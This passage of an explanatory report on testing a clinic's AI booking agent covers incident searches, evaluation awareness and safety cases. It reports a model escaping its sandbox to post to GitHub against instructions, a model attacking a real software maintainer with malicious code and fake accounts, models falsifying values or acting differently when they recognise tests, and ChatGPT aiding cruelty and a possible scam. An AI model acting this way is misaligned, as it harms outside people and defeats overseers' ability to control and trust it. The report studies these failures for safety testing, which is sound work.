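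Even a targeted search can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents, but it missed the fourth because it excluded a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. A clinic searching its logs for harm should therefore record which messages it searched as well as what it found.

### Failures that users reveal

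Conversations that go badly for the user can also reveal failures nobody has listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's model specification in these conversations as in others.

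Some of the examples are moral situations that few test writers would think of. In one, a user wanted to make a girl they liked cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly harsh ways to do it. In another, ChatGPT advised against asking someone for money, then wrote a polished request for a gift card that may have been part of a romance scam. In a separate test with expert labels, more capable judges were better at finding such problems, so this kind of search should improve as judges become more capable.

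However, it depends on how the user feels, and the victim is often someone else. The judge found the dating conversation only because the user became anxious while waiting for the girl to reply. In the clinic, the practice manager would be pleased to see Mr Hale get his appointment, and Ms Okafor takes no part in that conversation. The developers would have to look for harm in other ways, for example by following up patients whose appointments the agent moved.

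A complaint or a worsening mood is also a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Doubling the chance of finding a violation makes a search more efficient, but it doesn't show how many violations upset nobody. The clinic could estimate how many violations the search misses by having staff also read a random sample of the conversations where nobody seemed unhappy.

### Incidents that exposed untested situations

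A single event can show that a set of tests was incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the restrictions meant to isolate it) and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same barrier, so tests designed around those models had missed this behaviour.

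OpenAI paused access, built new tests from this and other incidents, and trained the model further. It reports that better results on those tests were associated with safer behaviour in use. Incidents are a good source of test scenarios because the situations in them have occurred. Although adding them makes a test set more complete, it doesn't make the set more representative, and the next model may find another way around its restrictions.

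In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test designed to measure hacking ability rather than how a model treats strangers.

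### When a model knows it is being tested

Turning an incident into a test helps only if models behave in the test as they would in use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60 percent of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or fewer.

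This looks like a large improvement, but the later models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed the targets were real. During the July incident, however, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so developers would be unwise to dismiss a test failure just because the model said that nothing was real.

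Replayed conversations give models much less reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, replays of them, and a range of traditional tests. They had a separate copy of the model guess whether each record came from a test, and searched the model's reasoning for signs of awareness, including "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

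| Source | Classified as a test | Metagaming | Model says it may be in an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76.0% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

All three rates for the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The classifier seemed to recognise traditional tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Moral scenarios have their own signs. For example, the clinic scenario about Ms Okafor sets out a tidy conflict in one paragraph and ends with a list of possible actions, unlike a real inbox.

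This comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the older model's replies may seem strange to the new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that such differences matter. They had 12 models judge 746 records of tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, a judge would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

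The judges' suspicions also depended on which model had written the replies in a real conversation. Replies by Claude models generally seemed more natural to judges from every company. Replacing the last reply, or even the last nine messages, did not remove this effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the judge. A clinic that switches to another company's model should therefore check whether the new agent finds the old agent's conversations suspicious.

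A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed the company's o3 model through training. In one test, the model had to record values that exceeded a limit, and could falsify them to avoid a penalty. Late in the training that built up its abilities, before any safety training, metagaming appeared in 54.9 percent of runs and misconduct in 95.2 percent. By release, the figures had fallen to 2.7 and 0.7 percent. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader.

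A clinic's agent that behaves well because it expects someone to check may behave worse when it believes nobody will, for example at midnight, when reception is closed. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT replies in real use and 0.01 percent of its employees' conversations with Codex. These low rates suggest that deployed models rarely reason openly about oversight, but they can't show how often models do so without saying it.

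Test scenarios can be realistic without using real conversations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) constructed scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably tell from deployment data, though they name scenario coverage as a limitation. The clinic could combine written scenarios with real records by placing a written dilemma, such as a teenager's request for privacy, in a copy of a real day's inbox. Before relying on the results, the developers should ask the agent's model to sort these altered inboxes from untouched ones. If it can, they should find out which details it used to tell them apart.

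## Which sufficiency claims can be defended

Anyone who releases an agent after testing it has decided that the tests were sufficient. Safety engineers record that decision in an assurance case, or safety case, which states what they claim about a system and why others should believe it. The same test results can justify one claim about the clinic agent but be far too weak to support another, so the wording of the claim matters as much as the number of scenarios.

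### How an assurance case works

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument connects those facts to the claim. The clinic's developers might claim that the agent gives away a sick patient's appointment in fewer than one in 100 requests to do so. Their evidence might be 300 such requests without a failure, and their argument would be that the 300 were a random sample.

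A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The clinic's claim would fail if all 300 patients had mentioned their illness in the same message as the request. Gohar and colleagues propose keeping a card for each defeater to record who raised it, when, which part of the system it concerns, and what risk remains after any fix. They have tried the cards on only two cases, but a clinic could easily copy the idea.

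UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles from the safety standards organisation UL, requires an assurance case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard lets the people who write this case define what "safe" means in it. Readers should therefore check how much risk that definition allows before they look at the evidence.

AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

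Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), challenges the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, though nobody had hidden anything. The crash shows that ordinary oversight can let a very harmful change through, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that deliberate sabotage would succeed as easily. Better test scores for Gemini would not resolve this objection. The reviewers also could not tell what counted as severe harm, whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, or how long the case remained valid.

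Outside reviewers can also reject a conclusion. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that people outside the developer always help search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument.

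### Five claims about the clinic agent

The clinic's developers could make any of the claims below. Each tells patients more than the one above it and is harder to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| We tested every listed combination n times | the list, a record of every run, and a check that each scenario has the features on its label | missing runs or wrong labels |
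| This generator has little new left to produce | independent outputs from one fixed model and prompt, sorted into categories | a new model version, refused subjects, or categories that are too broad |
| The failure rate on messages logged in a stated period is below p | a random sample of the log and a judge with a known error rate | messages missing from the log, or failures the judge overlooks |
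| That rate will hold next quarter within a stated margin | earlier forecasts compared with results, and a watch for changes | a new policy, model or group of users |
| We have covered every morally relevant situation | a complete list of such situations | one situation that is not on the list |

An auditor could check the claim about combinations from the records alone, but only if the labels are right. If 5 percent of scenarios lack a feature on their label and the developers run one scenario per combination, about 29 of the 576 combinations remain untested. With three separately written scenarios per combination, the expected number falls to about 0.07 (576 × 0.05³), provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because a generator that is bad at leaving a danger unstated could fail on the same combinations every time.

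This claim doesn't establish whether the agent passed, and extending it to untested scenarios would require assuming the uniformity hypothesis. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends identifying simplifications like this hypothesis and explaining why they are true enough for the decision. The developers could support the hypothesis by showing that results differ little between variants in the same cell.

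A low missing mass would support the claim about the generator. That claim doesn't describe the clinic's patients, so it belongs in a report on the test set, not in a statement about the agent's safety.

Of the five claims, the one about logged messages is the weakest that gives a failure rate for real situations. The limit from the rule of three has to allow for failures the judge misses. Suppose the judge finds no failures in 1,500 messages. The limit is 0.2 percent if the judge catches every failure, but rises to 3 ÷ (0.6 × 1,500), or about 0.33 percent, if it catches only 60 percent of them. The developers can estimate the judge's catch rate by planting known failures among the results.

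A claim about next quarter needs a record of successful forecasts, like the comparisons OpenAI made after releasing its models. Building that record takes years. If each quarterly forecast had only a 47 percent chance of being right, four in a row would still be right 5 percent of the time. Showing that at least nine in ten forecasts come true would take 29 correct quarterly forecasts in a row, or more than seven years. Several clinics using the same agent could pool their forecasts, but a faulty model update would make all of those forecasts wrong at once.

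Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that plans to use a coding agent. The safety case's claim also applies only for a limited period. The challenges they consider include the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim still applies, and code that has already gone out in products. The clinic has a similar problem, because switching off the agent would not restore an appointment a patient has already missed.

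No developer can defensibly claim to have covered every morally relevant situation. Nobody has a complete list, and if particularists such as Jonathan Dancy are right, no finite list could be complete. *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, calls its own requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to its lists.

The clinic could instead report how it searched for missing situations and what it found. For example, it might say that 12 of the last 2,000 messages it sampled (0.6 percent) raised a situation that no test scenario covered, and that it has since added scenarios for all 12.

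### One claim written out

The clinic could report its result on logged messages as follows.

> We estimate from a replay, with 95 percent confidence, that release 7 of our booking agent acted unacceptably on fewer than 0.5 percent of the messages within its domain that we received from 1 September to 30 November 2026. Its domain is messages in English about appointments from registered patients and staff. We drew 1,500 of these messages at random and replayed them to the agent with the inbox and calendar as they stood at the time. Two members of staff checked each reply and each change to the calendar. They found two unacceptable acts, neither of which would have endangered a life, and caught 95 of 100 failures that we had planted. Of the 1,500 messages, 225 raised a moral issue, and in 45 of those it would have been wrong simply to do what the message asked. Both unacceptable acts were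 responses to messages among those 45. The result does not cover messages that patients asked us to delete, messages outside the domain, or anything that happens after the agent's first response. It expires after 28 February 2027, or sooner if the model, its instructions, its tools or our privacy policy changes.

Two failures in 1,500 messages give an upper limit of 0.42 percent on the failure rate. If the staff miss one real failure in ten, which is about the worst rate consistent with the planted failures, the limit rises to 0.47 percent, still below the claimed 0.5 percent. But at 200 messages a day, a 0.5 percent failure rate means one unacceptable act a day, and the clinic has to decide whether that is tolerable. The section on moral situations is less reassuring, because two failures in the 45 messages where obedience would have been wrong are compatible with a failure rate of up to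 13 percent.

The layout follows *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, whose worked examples also state what the agent may not do, what the claim leaves out and when it expires. In one example, a bank's coding agent may propose changes but not merge them, and the claim expires after a month or after any material change. The draft also sets floors, conditions the agent must meet however good its average is. For example, the clinic might refuse to release any version that endangered a life in testing.

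### Tests an agent can pass by luck

The 45 messages deserve a separate count because an agent that always obeys would pass the other 180. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this kind of undeserved pass false acceptance. They imagine a car that joins a main road while another car approaches, with both holding a constant speed. The cars can collide only if

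|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

where xₑ and xₐ are the distances of the tested car and the approaching car from the merge point, vₑ and vₐ are their speeds, and d is the length of the danger zone on each side of that point. If the speeds are equal and d is 5 metres, the cars collide only when their distances differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never slows down for anyone will pass 81 percent of the tests.

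False rejection is the opposite error, in which a test fails a car for something it could not have prevented. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that found other vehicles responsible for 151 of the 192 simulated accidents produced by one testing tool. A moral scenario can be unfair in the same way if every action open to the agent is unacceptable. Failure counts can also mislead, since the 52 accidents produced by another tool represented four distinct cases.

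For a valid test of a car's judgment, Li and colleagues recommend short scenarios in which the car must give way, the situation is close to the limit of what it can handle, and it cannot pass without reacting. They also accept statistical estimates if the testers account for how often each kind of situation occurs and how severe the failures are.

Even a well-designed test supports a broader conclusion only if the system behaves consistently. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that five could pass a hard test but fail an easier one, contrary to what engineers often assume. When accelerating, all eight also violated the assumption that a car that completes a manoeuvre could complete it from any point along the way, and seven violated it when braking. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when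 it had already slowed to that speed from 30.

Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible until makers design autopilots to behave consistently. Their experiments covered simple encounters and no commercial robotaxis, so other systems may do better. But language models can change their decisions when only the wording of a scenario changes, so the clinic has no reason to assume that its agent is more consistent. The clinic should test clear cases as well as the hardest ones, and start some tests mid-conversation, such as when a receptionist hands a conversation back to the agent.

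### Making a claim easier to support

Narrowing the agent's domain reduces the number of situations a sufficiency claim must cover. Koopman and Widen note that safety engineers have often relied on human operators to keep a system within its limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. An agent without a human operator must recognise those limits itself.

Suppose that 40 of the clinic's 200 daily messages fall outside the agent's domain. The agent recognises 38 of them and passes them to staff, but handles the other two itself and fails on an average of one in five such messages. It also fails on 0.3 percent of the 160 messages inside its domain. That is about 0.4 failures a day outside the domain and 0.48 inside it, so nearly half of all failures come from the two messages a day that the agent doesn't recognise as outside its domain. The clinic should therefore measure how well the agent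 detects these messages as carefully as it measures how well the agent handles messages inside its domain.

Handing over also creates risks. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Koopman and Widen explain that a robotaxi that stops for safety may block the way. A clinic that hands messages to staff needs someone available to read them.

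The same goes for human approval of the agent's actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends checking how long people take to approve proposals and how often they reject them. If the logs show that staff approve everything without thinking, it classifies the agent as though nobody were approving its actions. The draft also suggests occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and blocking it before it can take effect. If receptionists caught 12 of 20 such proposals, and the agent made mistakes in 1 percent of its own proposals, about 0.4 percent of all its proposals would still be mistakes that the receptionists approved.

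A staged release provides evidence from real use while limiting the harm. The agent might first draft replies for staff to send, and then act on its own for a tenth of patients, chosen at random because volunteers may be easier to serve. If those patients send 20 messages a day, a month without failures would put the failure rate below about 0.5 percent, though this limit would be somewhat higher if several messages come from the same patient. If the agent actually failed on 5 percent of messages, there would be about 30 failures in a month, compared with 300 in a full release, and staff would probably notice within days. Unlike a replay, a staged release also shows how patients respond to the agent.

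After release, the developers can score their forecasts and act when one fails. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which attach a measurement and a threshold to a claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but a claim can be false even when no indicator has crossed its threshold. Lagging indicators record past harm, and leading indicators are meant to warn of harm before it happens. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, and it recommends checking the predictions of leading indicators against later outcomes.

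For the clinic, a leading indicator could be the share of messages that fit none of its categories, and a lagging one could be the number of patients harmed by a moved appointment. If a patient came to harm while every leading indicator looked normal, the clinic would know it needed better ones. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from slowing vehicles to grounding the whole fleet. The clinic could similarly require approval for every booking change before deciding whether to switch the agent off.

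### A record of what was tested

A coverage record helps readers see which claims the tests can support. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a record that lists the operating conditions, actions, possible consequences, evaluation methods and safeguards in the tests, and flags what is missing. The clinic's record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Tested | Gap |
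|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | weekday messages, correct calendar | nights, outdated calendar |
| Actions | moving a booking, replying, forwarding | cancelling a course of treatment |
| Possible consequences | harm to one patient | harm to several patients at once |
| Evaluation methods | staff read replies and check the calendar | no follow-up with affected patients |
| Safeguards | approval by reception | undoing a change after the patient has received a message |

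This is more useful than a percentage because a doctor or patient can look for a particular situation. The draft also grades the evidence behind a profile by whether the organisation only described its agent, ran its own tests, or had an independent assessor run them. The agent's autonomy, domain, permitted actions and controls are graded separately, and the overall grade is the lowest of the four. A clinic that had an independent assessor test the agent's permitted actions but only described its domain would therefore get the lowest grade overall.

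The paper includes no profiles for real deployments, and it lists which measures best predict real incidents as an open question. Until someone answers that question, a detailed record is good evidence of what the developers did, but only indirect evidence that the agent is safe.

### Whether published figures do more harm than good

Critics worry that people will trust coverage figures too much or try to raise them at the expense of safety. Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage, but they also warn that a coverage metric can become something "to fetishize", and that a set of easy tests, each covering a single item, can satisfy a criterion without challenging the system. One of their colleagues suggested in the University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020) that developers could give the public a coverage figure for an autonomous vehicle along with its pass rate, but these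 two numbers could easily mislead without the list of situations behind them.

Developers can also raise a coverage figure by shortening the list. If the clinic's developers have tested every combination except those with danger to life, they have covered 384 of 576, or 67 percent. Deleting "danger to life" from the table would raise coverage to 100 percent with no new tests.

Alexander and colleagues reply that calling a set of tests adequate implies that it covers an adequate range of situations. A supplier who says only that its agent "passed extensive testing" makes the same assumption but gives nobody a way to check it. This is a good argument for publishing coverage, but it doesn't solve the problem of tuning, because a published figure gives developers more reason to improve the figure itself.

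The clinic can make tuning harder by publishing the full list and every change to it, so that readers would notice a deletion. It can also hide some scenarios from the developers and replace them regularly, as the financial draft proposes for its shared benchmarks. A failure rate on newly logged messages is also hard to tune for, because the messages did not exist when the developers finished their work.

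Alexander and colleagues would never rely on coverage alone. They call the rationale for the aviation industry's coverage rule "extremely flimsy" but accept the rule as one part of a broader safety effort, in which several weak claims can together support a strong one. Combining claims works best when they have different weaknesses. For example, a random sample of real messages may include the teenagers that the clinic's table leaves out.

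A long safety case can create false confidence too, especially now that AI can write one that seems coherent even if nobody involved understands it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the person who approves a release to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, before seeing the results, the clinic's manager might have to predict which of ten new scenarios the agent will fail. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for their fictional company, but do not yet know how well they work in practice.
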